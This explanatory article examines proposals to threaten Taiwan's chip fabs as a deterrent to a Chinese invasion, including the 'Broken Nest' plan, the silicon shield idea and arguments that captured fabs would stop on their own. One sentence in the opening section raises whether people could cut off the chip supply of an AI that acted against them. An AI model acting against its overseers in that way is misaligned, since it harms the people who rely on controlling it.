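# Threats to Disable Taiwan's Chip Fabs as a Deterrent to Invasion

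## Taiwan's chip factories and the kinds of deterrence

Taiwan, an island off the coast of China, makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, including nearly all of those that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) systems. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Some American strategists have therefore proposed threatening that the chip factories would be disabled if China invaded, so that China would gain nothing from them and lose a great deal. Critics reject the idea for reasons that sometimes conflict. Some expect captured factories to stop working on their own, which would make the threat unnecessary. Others doubt that chips would affect a decision about war, or that any government would carry out the threat. The concentration of chipmaking on one island has also raised the separate question of whether people could cut off the chip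 supply of an AI that acted against them.

### What a fab does and what TSMC is

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries a circuit of tiny switches called transistors. The largest chips have tens of billions of them. A fab (short for fabrication plant) is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon up to 30 centimeters across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, print a pattern on it with light, etch that pattern into the material below and lay new material on top. They repeat this cycle for each layer, usually over two or three months, until the wafer holds several dozen large chips or many hundreds of small ones.

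Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometers (billionths of a meter). A smaller number means a newer process that packs more transistors into the same area, although the numbers no longer match any particular dimension on the chip. Leading-edge chips are made with the newest processes. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, fabs need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to make chips at 5 nanometers or below, including the AI chips used in data centers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and Taiwan's fabs also depend on other foreign machines and materials.

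Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, runs the most important of these fabs. The engineer Morris Chang founded it in 1987 with money from the Taiwanese government, the Dutch company Philips and private investors. At the time, chip companies usually designed their own chips and made them in their own fabs, as Intel and Samsung still do. TSMC made only chips that other companies had designed. Such a manufacturer is called a foundry, and its customers that own no fabs, such as Nvidia, Apple and AMD, are called fabless.

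The arrangement suits the customers because a leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars, becomes outdated quickly and pays for itself only if it runs almost full. Few designers sell enough chips to fill one. A foundry combines orders from many designers, and since it sells no chips of its own, they can share their designs without helping a competitor. Higher volume also gives the foundry more practice, which reduces the number of defective chips per wafer. TSMC shipped 15 million large wafers in 2025, against 2.3 million for its American rival GlobalFoundries, according to News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026).

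But a fabless company has no factory of its own to fall back on, and another company's spare fab would seldom help. The OECD database lists only 48 fabs worldwide that can make logic chips (which compute, whereas memory chips store data) with processes below 20 nanometers, and some of those make chips only for their owners.

### How much of the world's supply comes from Taiwan

Writers usually put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at 90 or 92 percent. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, used 92 percent in 2023. The US Commerce Department wrote "more than 90%" in April 2024, and *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) repeated that figure in August 2026 without giving the year it applied to. The figure is probably much older. *Taiwan as a Partner in the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Hsu, 2022) still relied on regional data for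 2019, and put processes below 10 nanometers at only 2 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity. The 92 percent share therefore covered a very small part of the industry, which hardly any company but TSMC had entered at the time. Rivals have since entered it, and Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did (TechInsights, *McClean Report May 2026*, 2026).

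Newer counts give lower figures, which vary with the chips they include. In September 2025, according to the OECD, Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers a month for logic chips below 20 nanometers, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. Taiwan's share of world capacity was therefore at most 56 percent, since South Korea and others also make such chips. The below-20-nanometer category includes processes more than ten years old. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports figures from the market research firm TrendForce, apparently for 2023, that give Taiwan 68 percent of capacity at 16 nanometers and below, and 80 percent of capacity that uses EUV machines. For the newest processes, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* credits TSMC with the vast majority of world capacity but gives no percentage for Taiwan. A fair guess for Taiwan's share in late 2026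 would be a little over half of advanced logic capacity, broadly defined, and perhaps four fifths of leading-edge capacity. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, from 2026, still gives a figure of about 90 percent.

The figures for shares of revenue are more recent, but they are easy to confuse with shares of production. TSMC received 75 percent of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). TrendForce, which counts somewhat differently, put its share at 64.4 percent for 2024 and 69.9 percent for 2025, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) reported. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, used a much broader definition of the market and expected TSMC's share to be only 44 percent in 2026. All of these figures are for TSMC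 rather than Taiwan, so they include what it earns from its fabs in Arizona, Japan and mainland China and leave out Taiwan's other chipmakers.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, primarily in Taiwan. A report covered by the Taipei Times in April (2026) reached the same view of the company's role. New fabs abroad will change this only slowly. The economist Lien Hsien-ming expected less than 15 percent of TSMC's advanced processes to be in the United States by the end of President Trump's term (Focus Taiwan, 2026), although the company has since added $100 billion to its American plans (Deutscher, 2026).

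AI chips are nonetheless a small part of what these fabs make. An AI chip needs a logic chip from a leading-edge fab, stacks of fast memory, and special packaging that joins them. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of that memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Most of the rest goes into phones, personal computers and ordinary servers, so stopping the fabs would also stop production of chips for those products.

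### The dispute, and three ways to discourage an attack

The dispute between Beijing and Taipei dates from the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communists won the mainland and founded the People's Republic of China, while the defeated government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan, which it has run ever since and which became a democracy in the 1990s. Beijing regards the island as a part of China that it has yet to recover. It says it would prefer to do so peacefully, but it keeps the option of force. The United States has diplomatic relations with Beijing and sells weapons to Taipei, and it has usually declined to say whether it would fight for Taiwan, a policy called strategic ambiguity. Around 2000 Kirsten Armstrong listed six events, none related to factories, that Taiwanese military experts thought likely to bring on an attack: a declaration of independence, upheaval on the island,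 a decline in its armed forces, foreign interference, a long refusal to discuss unification, or a Taiwanese nuclear weapon.

To deter someone is to persuade them not to act by making them expect a bad result. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence in a 1959 paper, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, when Washington was relying on nuclear weapons to protect Western Europe. A defender deters by denial when it keeps enough force in place to convince the attacker that an attack would probably fail. It deters by punishment when it threatens harm, such as the bombing of the attacker's cities, that would outweigh the value of the territory to the attacker, even though carrying out the threat may do nothing to save that territory.

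Denial of gains means making sure that an attacker who wins does not get what was valuable about the target. Despite the similar name, it differs from Snyder's denial, in which the defender aims to defeat the attack, because it matters only if the attack succeeds.

A bank robbery shows how the three kinds of deterrence differ. Suppose a robber sees a one-in-two chance of taking 100 in cash, and puts the expected penalty, mainly prison, at 20. The robbery is worth 50 minus 20, or 30, so the robber goes ahead. Each kind of deterrence can, on its own, lower that value to minus 10. In denial, the bank buys a better vault, which cuts the chance of success to one in ten. In punishment, the courts lengthen the sentence until the expected penalty is 60. In denial of gains, the bank hides a dye capsule among the notes that ruins most of them once they leave the building, so the robber expects only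 20 from a successful raid.

Threatening to disable Taiwan's chip fabs can deter an invader only to the extent that it wants the fabs. In the same way, dye that ruins stolen cash deters only a robber who came for the cash, not someone who has a grudge against the banker or wants the building. A vault and a prison sentence don't have this limit.

The same holds for Taiwan. Beijing would win the fabs, but also the territory, the naval position, and an end to the civil war on its own terms. Disabling the fabs removes only the first of these gains. If the others are large enough to justify a war, denial of gains fails even if the fabs are completely disabled.

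Disabling the fabs can also count as punishment, because China's electronics industry buys Taiwanese chips, over $100 billion worth in 2021. Losing that supply would hurt China even if its leaders never hoped to own the factories. The same act can therefore deny Beijing a prize it hopes to win and punish it by cutting off a supply it already has. The broken nest proposal, the best-known plan of this kind, relies on punishment more than its critics sometimes acknowledge.

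Deterrence by denial of gains and deterrence by punishment depend on different facts. Denial works only if Chinese leaders want the fabs and believe they could run them. Punishment works only if China would suffer badly without Taiwanese chips, and the same stoppage would also hurt Taiwan, the United States and everyone else who buys from TSMC. In either case, the threat adds only the damage that the war would not cause anyway, so it changes little if Chinese leaders already expect an invasion to stop the fabs.

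Kumar writes that many now treat a British operation from the Second World War as a model for dealing with TSMC if China invades. On July 3, 1940, after France had surrendered to Germany, the British navy attacked the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria so that Germany could not take the ships. The attack is a clear example of keeping something valuable from an enemy, but a poor example of deterrence, because France had already fallen and Britain was not trying to prevent an invasion. A government that threatens the fabs has a harder task than sinking ships, because it must convince Beijing early enough that the threat never has to be carried out.

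### The silicon shield

The belief that chips protect Taiwan is older than any of the plans to disable its fabs. *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000) set it out in the International Herald Tribune that September. Washington was then considering a missile shield for East Asia, and Craig Addison, a writer in Hong Kong and former editor of the magazine Electronic Business Asia, replied that Taiwan's information technology industry already shielded it. The island had become the third-largest maker of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan, so an attack would cut off much of the world's supply and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. Addison (2001) made much the same case in the Taipei Times when introducing a book on the subject, *Silicon Shield: Taiwan's Protection Against Chinese Attack*.

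The article makes two claims that later writers often conflate. One is that China would have to "think long and hard" before it damaged Taiwan's economy. The other is that the United States would intervene, which Addison thought "highly probable" given how much American industry depended on the island.

Addison's case for Chinese restraint is the weaker of the two. The companies his article names as victims are American, such as IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco. Addison argued that China's president at the time, Jiang Zemin, would understand the damage because he was a trained engineer and former minister of electronics whose son was a partner in a Shanghai fab. But understanding the harm to other countries would give China a reason for restraint only if those countries would retaliate, in which case its restraint depends on American intervention after all, or if China needed the chips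 itself. Hsieh (2019), summarizing Addison's thesis, gives China's fear for its own economy as the reason. That reason was weak in 2000 but has grown stronger as Chinese manufacturers have come to rely on Taiwanese chips.

Addison offered two historical precedents for American intervention. In 1996 China fired test missiles into the Taiwan Strait before the island's first free presidential election, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Addison read the deployment partly as a warning against disrupting Taiwan's exports, though the missiles and the election seem enough to explain it. The second precedent was the 1991 Gulf War, which Addison said the United States and its allies fought more for Kuwait's oil than for Kuwait. That war supports the claim that outsiders will fight for a resource they need, but it weakens the claim that the resource deters invaders, since Iraq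 invaded Kuwait anyway, partly for its oil.

The article does not consider that China might want to capture the fabs and run them. Addison imagined Chinese forces wrecking a fab, perhaps without knowing what they were doing to the world's computer supply. In the later proposals, Taiwan or the United States would disable the fabs, which is in tension with the older idea. A threat to do so may give Beijing one more reason not to invade. But if Americans would fight for Taiwan to keep the chips coming, a plan to destroy the fabs removes part of their reason to fight.

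## The proposal to destroy the fabs if China invades

The broken nest proposal comes from *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's quarterly. *Broken Nest* recommended that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, as part of a wider plan to make the island a burden for China to hold. Jared McKinney taught strategy at the US Air Force's Air University, and Peter Harris is a political scientist at Colorado State University. The title comes from a Chinese proverb meaning that no eggs stay whole beneath a broken nest.

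### The case against relying on a threat of war

McKinney and Harris base their argument on the military balance. China could do little about the American carriers that came in 1996, but it then built missiles that can hit such ships. By 2021 they believed that China could probably take Taiwan even if American forces fought to defend it. An analyst with connections in the Chinese navy had told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond.

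A single unnamed analyst is weak support for such a fast timetable. In *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, a 2024 ChinaTalk interview with both authors, McKinney himself stressed how difficult an invasion would be. American planners in 1944 wanted three soldiers for every Japanese defender on the island, and at that ratio China would have to land about half a million soldiers today. But the proposal requires only that Chinese leaders might expect to win, whether or not they would, because the prospect of defeat would then no longer deter them.

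Some American analysts want the United States to promise explicitly to defend Taiwan. McKinney and Harris think Beijing would have good reason to doubt that promise, since a war between the two countries would be ruinous even for the winner and could turn nuclear. Deterrence would then fail if Chinese leaders concluded that the United States would stay out, or would intervene and lose. Sending more American forces to the region would start an arms race that the United States could not easily win.

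An American promise to fight could also be dangerous if Beijing believed it. McKinney told ChinaTalk that if China expects the United States to fight, it has a reason to open the war by striking American ships and aircraft in the region. If China is unsure, it may hold off on that strike and send its troop ships within reach of American weapons. Harris added that threats well short of a world war could be enough to stop an invasion, and the broken nest proposal is an attempt to assemble such threats.

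The proposal aims to make Taiwan "unwantable". McKinney and Harris borrow the idea from Mao Zedong, who told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not want the island even if the United States sent it back at once, because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. Kissinger was not offering to return it, so Mao gave up nothing by saying this, but the remark shows a Chinese leader weighing Taiwan against other interests. The proposal depends on Mao's successors doing the same. They have promised to complete a basic modernization of the country by 2035 and to make it a great modern power by 2049, and McKinney and Harris expect them to hesitate if taking Taiwan would put both goals out of reach. McKinney and Harris admit that no threat would stop leaders who were ready to invade whatever the consequences, but they point out that China has found the status quo tolerable in the past.

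### The threats and the reassurance

Taiwan's threat to destroy the fabs is meant to ensure that a Chinese victory would bring an economic crisis for China. TSMC was China's most important chip supplier in 2021, and only Samsung could make comparable chips. McKinney and Harris put China's own production at 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020. They later gave a figure of 16 percent, which probably includes foreign companies' fabs in China. If TSMC stopped production, China's high-tech industries would run short of chips during a major war, and the damage would last for years. The Communist Party bases much of its claim to rule on growth and order, so its leaders would have cause to fear for their position.

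Beijing would have to believe the threat, and the article suggests several ways to convince it. Taiwan could build a mechanism that would destroy the fabs automatically once an invasion was certain. Its leaders could announce in advance that they would never let an enemy have the industry, which would make it embarrassing to back down. The United States could plan to evacuate the engineers and give them refuge, so that China would capture neither working fabs nor the people who know how to run them. The article cites Sweden's threat to wreck its own iron mines during the Second World War as a precedent.

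Two further measures would keep China from falling back on its own fabs or on Samsung's. Taiwan would prepare missiles to hit fabs on the mainland, including the Shanghai plant of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The United States, South Korea and other allies would plan beforehand to stop exporting chips to China.

Under the rest of the package, which has little to do with chips, Taiwan would buy sea mines, mobile rocket launchers and truck-mounted anti-ship missiles. It would also prepare its people for civil disobedience and perhaps for guerrilla war, which might spread to the mainland. Washington would work with its allies, especially Japan, to broaden sanctions and isolate China politically. Most drastically, it might signal that it would let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons if China attacked Taiwan, which would reverse decades of American policy.

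McKinney and Harris call these punishments nonmilitary, but only the American ones are. Taiwan would fire missiles at Chinese factories and fight an occupation. McKinney and Harris also say that the strategy depends on Washington doing nothing that Beijing would interpret as an act of war, since China might otherwise attack American forces first. Joint plans to destroy the fabs and cut off China's chips would come close to meeting that description.

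The other half of the proposal aims to make peace more attractive to Beijing. It uses the term "cost of restraint" for what Beijing gives up by not invading. According to the proposal, this cost has risen because people in Taiwan identify less and less with the mainland and Beijing suspects Washington of encouraging the change. To lower it, the United States would state that it regards Taiwan's status as undetermined and has no plans to support independence, while still opposing any use of force. It might also reduce its forces nearby, but only once the new threats were credible. Beijing could then wait without feeling that it was losing Taiwan for good. Some of the threats would work against this, however, because Taiwanese missiles aimed at Shanghai are unlikely to reassure Beijing.

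McKinney and Harris say that none of the punishments would be enough on its own. A made-up example shows how they could still deter an invasion when combined with reassurance. Suppose Chinese leaders value an invasion at 30, after subtracting the ordinary losses of war, and continued peace at 10. Losing TSMC's chips would lower the invasion's value by 10 and sanctions would lower it by another 5, leaving it at 15, still more than peace. If reassurance also raised the value of peace to 20, they would prefer to wait. Reassurance alone would fail, because peace at 20 would still be worth less to them than an invasion at 30.

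The threat's effect depends on how likely Beijing thinks Taiwan is to carry it out. With the same numbers, if Beijing saw only an even chance that Taiwan would destroy the fabs, the threat would count for 5 rather than 10. Invasion would then be worth 20, the same as peace.

"Broken Nest" concedes that its plan means accepting that China can probably conquer Taiwan, and preparing to destroy key industry there at great economic cost. But it argues that demolishing the fabs, or even a long insurgency, would do far less harm to Taiwan's people than a war between the United States and China fought on and around their island.

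### The silicon shield and the dark forest

In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) named two inspirations for the article, one of which was the silicon shield. By 2021 China also depended on Taiwan's chips, so a threat to stop making them could influence Beijing directly, whether or not the United States came to Taiwan's defense.

The other inspiration was *The Dark Forest*, a science fiction novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. In the novel, the universe is full of hostile civilizations that hide because any other that found them might destroy them. When an alien fleet sets out to conquer Earth, the hero threatens to broadcast the position of the aliens' home world, which would also reveal Earth's position and doom both worlds. The aliens believe the threat and stop. McKinney took from the story the idea that a defender can hold off an invader by threatening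 something that would gravely harm both.

The fab threat is weaker than its fictional model. Liu's aliens would lose everything, whereas China would lose a supply of chips and some years of growth. The humans in the novel have little to lose by carrying out the threat, because they expect the invaders to wipe them out anyway, but the people of a conquered Taiwan would have to live without their most valuable industry. Liu also shows how such a threat can stop working. In the sequel, *Death's End*, the aliens attack as soon as control of the broadcast passes to a person who they correctly judge will not use it.

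### How the proposal changed after 2021

In January 2024 McKinney and Harris returned to the subject in a monograph, *Deterrence Gap*, arguing that China would probably invade within ten years. They put the probability toward the upper end of a range from 51 to 80 percent, although only 10 percent of the specialists in a recent survey had thought an invasion probable. Their main reason was that the obstacles that once held China back, such as Taiwan's superior air force, had weakened one after another and had not been replaced. In a podcast also called *Deterrence Gap*, they counted only three remaining deterrents: Taiwan's limited defenses, the threat of Western economic warfare, and possible U.S. intervention.

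In their 2021 article, McKinney and Harris had argued that the United States could blunt China's military gains but not reverse them. In the monograph, they expected the United States and its partners to counter many of those gains eventually, with new American bombers and submarines arriving by about 2030. That made the years before then the most dangerous, since Beijing might prefer to act while it still had the advantage.

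They now called the threat to the fabs "scorched tech" and treated it as a stopgap for those years. Together with the prospect of an insurgency, it was meant to deter China until Taiwan and the United States had stronger deterrents ready. For the longer term, they put more trust in a Taiwanese reserve force that could keep fighting in the cities after a landing.

McKinney and Harris also gave a new reason for the threat. American export controls were already cutting China off from the most advanced chips, and they feared that China might seize the fabs if it could neither make such chips nor buy them. They wrote that the best way to deter a seizure was to show that Taiwan was able and willing to destroy the fabs. Taiwanese officials had said they had no plans to do so, and McKinney and Harris concluded that the silicon shield had become a "Silicon Magnet".

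The fabs could attract China in this way without being its main reason to invade. Critics had objected that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips. McKinney and Harris replied that they had never claimed that chips explained that desire. They were looking for ways to change what China would gain and lose by invading at a particular time, and for that purpose the fabs only need to have some effect on the balance.

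By December 2024 McKinney had come to prefer disabling the machines remotely to demolition. Bloomberg had reported in May that ASML could shut down its EUV machines remotely. McKinney thought this could stop nearly all the machines at once, with less risk of an accident, and that involving ASML and the Dutch government would make the threat more believable. The weak point was communication, because China could, before invading, cut the 15 undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet.

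This preference seems to conflict with another of his arguments. Some critics feared that demolition would make the worst outcome permanent. McKinney answered that permanence was the purpose, since the threat deters less if an invader can hope to have working fabs one day. Demolition seems to serve that purpose better than a remote command, because a machine that has been switched off may be easier to restore than one that has been destroyed.

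McKinney also corrected a version of the proposal, spread by sources linked to Beijing, in which the United States planned to blow up TSMC. The 2021 article had proposed that Taiwan's leaders, with American support, decide whether to destroy the fabs, and only if China invaded. By then he claimed only that Taiwan and the Netherlands were strengthening deterrence "on the margin", and he wrote that the practical effect was hard to measure.

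McKinney's next project, *Closing the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (McKinney and Hinck 2025), focused on Taiwan's own defenses. The volume, written largely by military officers, recommends drones, anti-ship missiles, mobile air defenses, better satellite communications, a sturdier power supply and a civil guard. The officers who ran its war games estimated that Taiwan could acquire the weapons it needed for about $14 billion over five years. McKinney's introduction lists the silicon shield, which it dates from 2000 to 2022, among the restraints on China that have weakened. Neither the introduction nor the conclusion proposes destroying the fabs. The editors were looking for low-cost, low-risk measures, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean that McKinney had given up the idea.

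### Punishment or denial of gains

McKinney and Harris use Snyder's distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment, and classify their proposal as punishment. They doubt that anyone can reliably threaten to defeat the invasion itself, so they count anything else that makes an invasion less attractive as a punishment. McKinney's introduction to McKinney and Hinck keeps this broad definition, since it counts any strategic goals the attacker would fail to reach as losses from war. On that definition, China would suffer a punishment if it captured Taiwan but found no working fabs there.

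This broad category combines two threats that work on different motives. The 2021 article was mostly about punishment in the ordinary sense. It focused mainly on the Chinese industries that would run out of Taiwanese chips, and only briefly mentioned the belief that China would gain a technological prize.

By 2024, McKinney and Harris had become more worried about an invader who wanted the fabs. They wrote that there would soon be no Taiwanese chips left to take away from China. McKinney ended his December article by calling for a fully credible threat to deny China the gains of an invasion.

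Other parts of the package also mix punishment and denial. Sea mines and anti-ship missiles could sink an invasion fleet, which is denial in Snyder's sense, but the authors expected Taiwan's defense to fail in the end and valued the weapons for the losses they would cause. Guerrilla war would punish the occupiers and also deny them a province they could govern. Sanctions and nuclear-armed neighbors would only be punishment. Punishment is a fair label for the whole package, but the threat to the fabs is also denial of gains.

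## The view that captured fabs would stop without being destroyed

TSMC's chairman, Taiwan's security chief and several American analysts have said that captured fabs would stop working without anyone destroying them. The fabs depend on machines, materials and services from abroad, which an army cannot seize on the island. On this view, the broken nest proposal would have Taiwan wreck its main industry to achieve something that would happen anyway.

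### Who would cut the fabs off

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would leave the company's fabs "not operable", NBC Bay Area reported. He was speaking in a CNN interview that aired on July 31, 2022, two days before US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," Liu said. Van Gerven's *TSMC chairman* quotes him as saying that the fabs need a "real-time connection with the outside world" for chemicals, materials, spare parts and software that diagnoses faults. Liu also thought that chips would probably not be the most important worry in such a war, according to the Taipei Times. He had an obvious interest in this message, since TSMC did not want to tempt Beijing or give Washington a reason to bomb it.

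Taiwan's government made the same argument that autumn. Bloomberg reported on October 7 that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants in the worst case. Five days later Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, denied that any such plans were under way, according to Taiwan News. The Edge Singapore reported that Chen told lawmakers TSMC would be useless to Beijing, because the United States and other countries could stop its production without destroying the plants.

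David Sacks, a Taiwan specialist (not the investor of the same name who has advised President Trump), made a fuller case in May 2023 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. He argued that if China took the island, Washington could forbid American companies to support the fabs, and China would then be unable to maintain the captured equipment, let alone keep up with competitors in a fast-moving industry.

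In Liu's account, the war itself cuts the fabs off from parts, chemicals and data, whereas Chen and Sacks had an embargo in mind. Maremonti (2026), in *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*, expects even a blockade to have much the same effect as war, as insurers withdraw, ships avoid the strait and foreign engineers leave. Beijing has little reason to doubt that the fabs would stop, because nobody has to decide to stop them. But the effect might end with the fighting. If China won and reopened the ports, suppliers could deliver again unless their governments stopped them. From then on, only an embargo would keep the fabs idle, and it would have to last as long as China held the island.

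Sacks also thought that talk of demolishing the fabs was itself harmful. Chinese state media began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" in February 2023, and China's foreign minister repeated the phrase a month later. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, proposed destroying the fabs and then received an award from Taiwan's president. A Chinese spokesperson responded that Taiwan's ruling party had been selling the island away. Sacks feared that people in Taiwan would come to distrust the United States as a partner and be less willing to resist an invasion. A plan to withhold spare parts after a conquest is much less useful to propagandists.

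### What would run out, and how soon

Electricity would probably fail first. A fab runs day and night, and even a short power cut can ruin the wafers inside its machines. Taiwan imports about 97 percent of its energy, and TSMC alone used about a tenth of the island's electricity in 2023, according to Maremonti. Much of the island's electricity comes from liquefied natural gas, and Taiwan can store only a couple of weeks' supply. A war or a blockade could therefore stop the fabs within days or weeks. The power shortage would do little to keep them stopped after a Chinese victory, since China would then hold the ports and could bring in fuel.

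Helium stocks last somewhat longer. Fabs use the gas to cool equipment and prevent contamination, and they have no substitute for it. The United States produces 43 percent of the world's helium and Qatar 33 percent, and Taiwan buys most of its supply from Qatar. This dependence caused alarm in 2026, when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz after American and Israeli strikes. In mid-April Taiwan said its stocks would sustain chip production until mid-May, while South Korea expected its own to last until mid-June. TSMC still dominated the foundry market in the third quarter, so its fabs evidently found more helium or managed with less.

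Recycling may be part of the explanation. Maremonti notes that many advanced chipmakers can recover 90 to 95 percent of the helium they use. At 90 percent recovery, a store of helium that would otherwise last one month would last ten. A helium embargo would also be hard to organize, because Qatar is a large supplier of gas to China and might well keep selling to fabs under Chinese control.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive film that takes the circuit pattern, fits Liu's description better. It comes from Japan, as do many other specialty chemicals, and *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) lists these chemicals among the inputs that every leading-edge fab needs. German companies such as Merck KGaA and BASF are also important suppliers of chemicals and materials. A fab uses up photoresist with every wafer and cannot stockpile it for years because it spoils. Changing suppliers is slow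 because engineers tune the whole process to one formula. A Japanese embargo would probably disrupt production within months.

The machines would fail more slowly and less predictably. The later models of EUV machine contain as many as 700,000 components, which ASML buys from about 800 suppliers. These include the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes the optics, and Trumpf, which makes the laser amplifiers that the machine needs to produce its light. The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, so China has none of its own to strip for parts. A captured machine would run until a part failed that nobody in China could replace. How long that took would depend largely on the spare parts already on the island.

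American companies hold a similar position in other steps. Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that lay down thin layers of material and etch them away, and KLA makes machines that find defects a few nanometers across. Sacks quotes Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, which describes these companies as part of a "small oligopoly" whose machinery is irreplaceable. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes comparable equipment for some steps, so Japan would have to join an American embargo. A fab that lost its inspection tools might keep running for a while, but its engineers would find it harder and harder to tell why wafers were defective.

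Sacks combines two effects that would hurt China by different amounts. Machines would break down without maintenance, which would stop production. A fab that couldn't get new machines would fall behind its competitors, which is more certain but a much smaller loss. TSMC began making 2-nanometer chips in volume at the end of 2025. If China captured those fabs and kept them running without ever improving them, they would probably still be ahead of anything on the mainland for years.

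An embargo on design software would take even longer to have an effect, because a fab could go on making chips whose designs were already finished. (The software Liu mentioned is a different kind, which finds faults in the manufacturing equipment.) Engineers cannot design or check an advanced chip without design software, and three companies control most of the market: Cadence and Synopsys, which are American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned company registered in Oregon. All three rely on American technology and come under American export controls, according to Maremonti. Washington has also been inconsistent about restricting this software. The Trump administration lifted its restrictions on selling it to China in July 2025.

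The engineers are mostly Taiwanese, so they are the only item on the list that China could capture along with the island. Running a leading-edge process takes constant small adjustments, and much of the knowledge of how to make them is unwritten. Pham and Scholten point out that this knowledge takes decades to build and that money cannot quickly replace it. If the engineers fled or refused to work, production would suffer at once, even if every machine were intact. But many of them have homes and families on the island, and Taiwan does not seem to have prepared for their departure. Its defense minister said in October 2022 that none of the military's war games had included evacuating TSMC's staff.

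Production of leading-edge chips would thus very probably stop within months of an invasion, and quite possibly within days. Whether it stayed stopped would depend mainly on the supply of photoresist and machine parts, and therefore on whether the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany all maintained an embargo. They would be under pressure to lift it. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense whom McKinney quotes, said in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars within a year. An embargo would cause much the same chip shortage, but these governments could end it at any time. China could also retaliate. It has already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth elements, on which chipmakers in Europe and Taiwan depend heavily.

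### Whether the dependence itself deters

Sacks wrote mainly about what would happen after a conquest. Phuong Pham, a doctoral student in political science at the University of Rochester, and Melle Scholten, a lecturer at the University of Twente, argue that the fabs' dependence on other countries helps prevent one.

Pham and Scholten begin by arguing that trade in most goods protects a country poorly, because an invader can often capture the source. Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War for that reason, and Russia could likewise gain much of what it wanted in Ukraine, such as gas and farmland, by taking territory. They add that dependence on trade can even lead to war, citing the political scientist Dale Copeland. He holds that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and that leaders who rely heavily on imports and expect to lose them may attack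 to secure them.

TSMC is only one part of a production chain that runs through many countries, and conquering Taiwan would not give China the parts of that chain that are abroad. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. They think the older idea of a silicon shield gives too much credit to TSMC alone. By this reasoning, if TSMC could make leading-edge chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs, it would be a reason to invade, because China could seize the fabs, keep them running and move to the front of the industry. Making more of its supplies at home would therefore help protect Taiwan against a blockade but also make it more worth capturing.

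The argument is strongest for inputs that have no substitute. If a fab needs ten inputs and has only nine, it makes nothing. If China could produce inferior substitutes, the fab would make something, but losses would compound at each step. If Chinese substitutes at five steps each spoiled a fifth of the remaining wafers, only about a third would survive all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A commercial chipmaker could hardly compete with losses that high, but a government that wanted chips for its armed forces might accept them.

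Pham and Scholten tested the wider theory in a journal article, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). The article covers all international crises and examines which escalated, comparing ordinary trade with trade through complex supply chains that cross many borders. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each crisis as a combination of conditions and checks which combinations go together with a given outcome. They conclude that complex supply chains promote peace on the whole, and that moving production back home can endanger it. They use a case study of the chip industry to illustrate how this might work between Beijing, Taipei and Washington.

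Results from this method usually come as two percentages, consistency and coverage. In an invented set of 100 crises, 60 ended without fighting. The opponents shared complex supply chains in 20 of the 100, and 18 of those 20 ended peacefully. Consistency is the share of cases with the condition (shared supply chains) that also had the outcome (peace), here 18 of 20, or 90 percent. Coverage is the share of all cases with the outcome that also had the condition, here 18 of 60, or 30 percent. Neither percentage measures how far the risk of war would fall if two particular countries came to depend on each other in this way.

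In the same example, 42 of the other 80 crises (about 53 percent) also ended peacefully. Countries that share complex supply chains tend to be rich and are often allies, which could explain much of the difference between 90 and 53 percent. A set of crises also leaves out disputes that never became crises, so it cannot show whether such supply chains prevent them. The chip industry is an uncertain illustration because many things besides chips could explain why China has not invaded.

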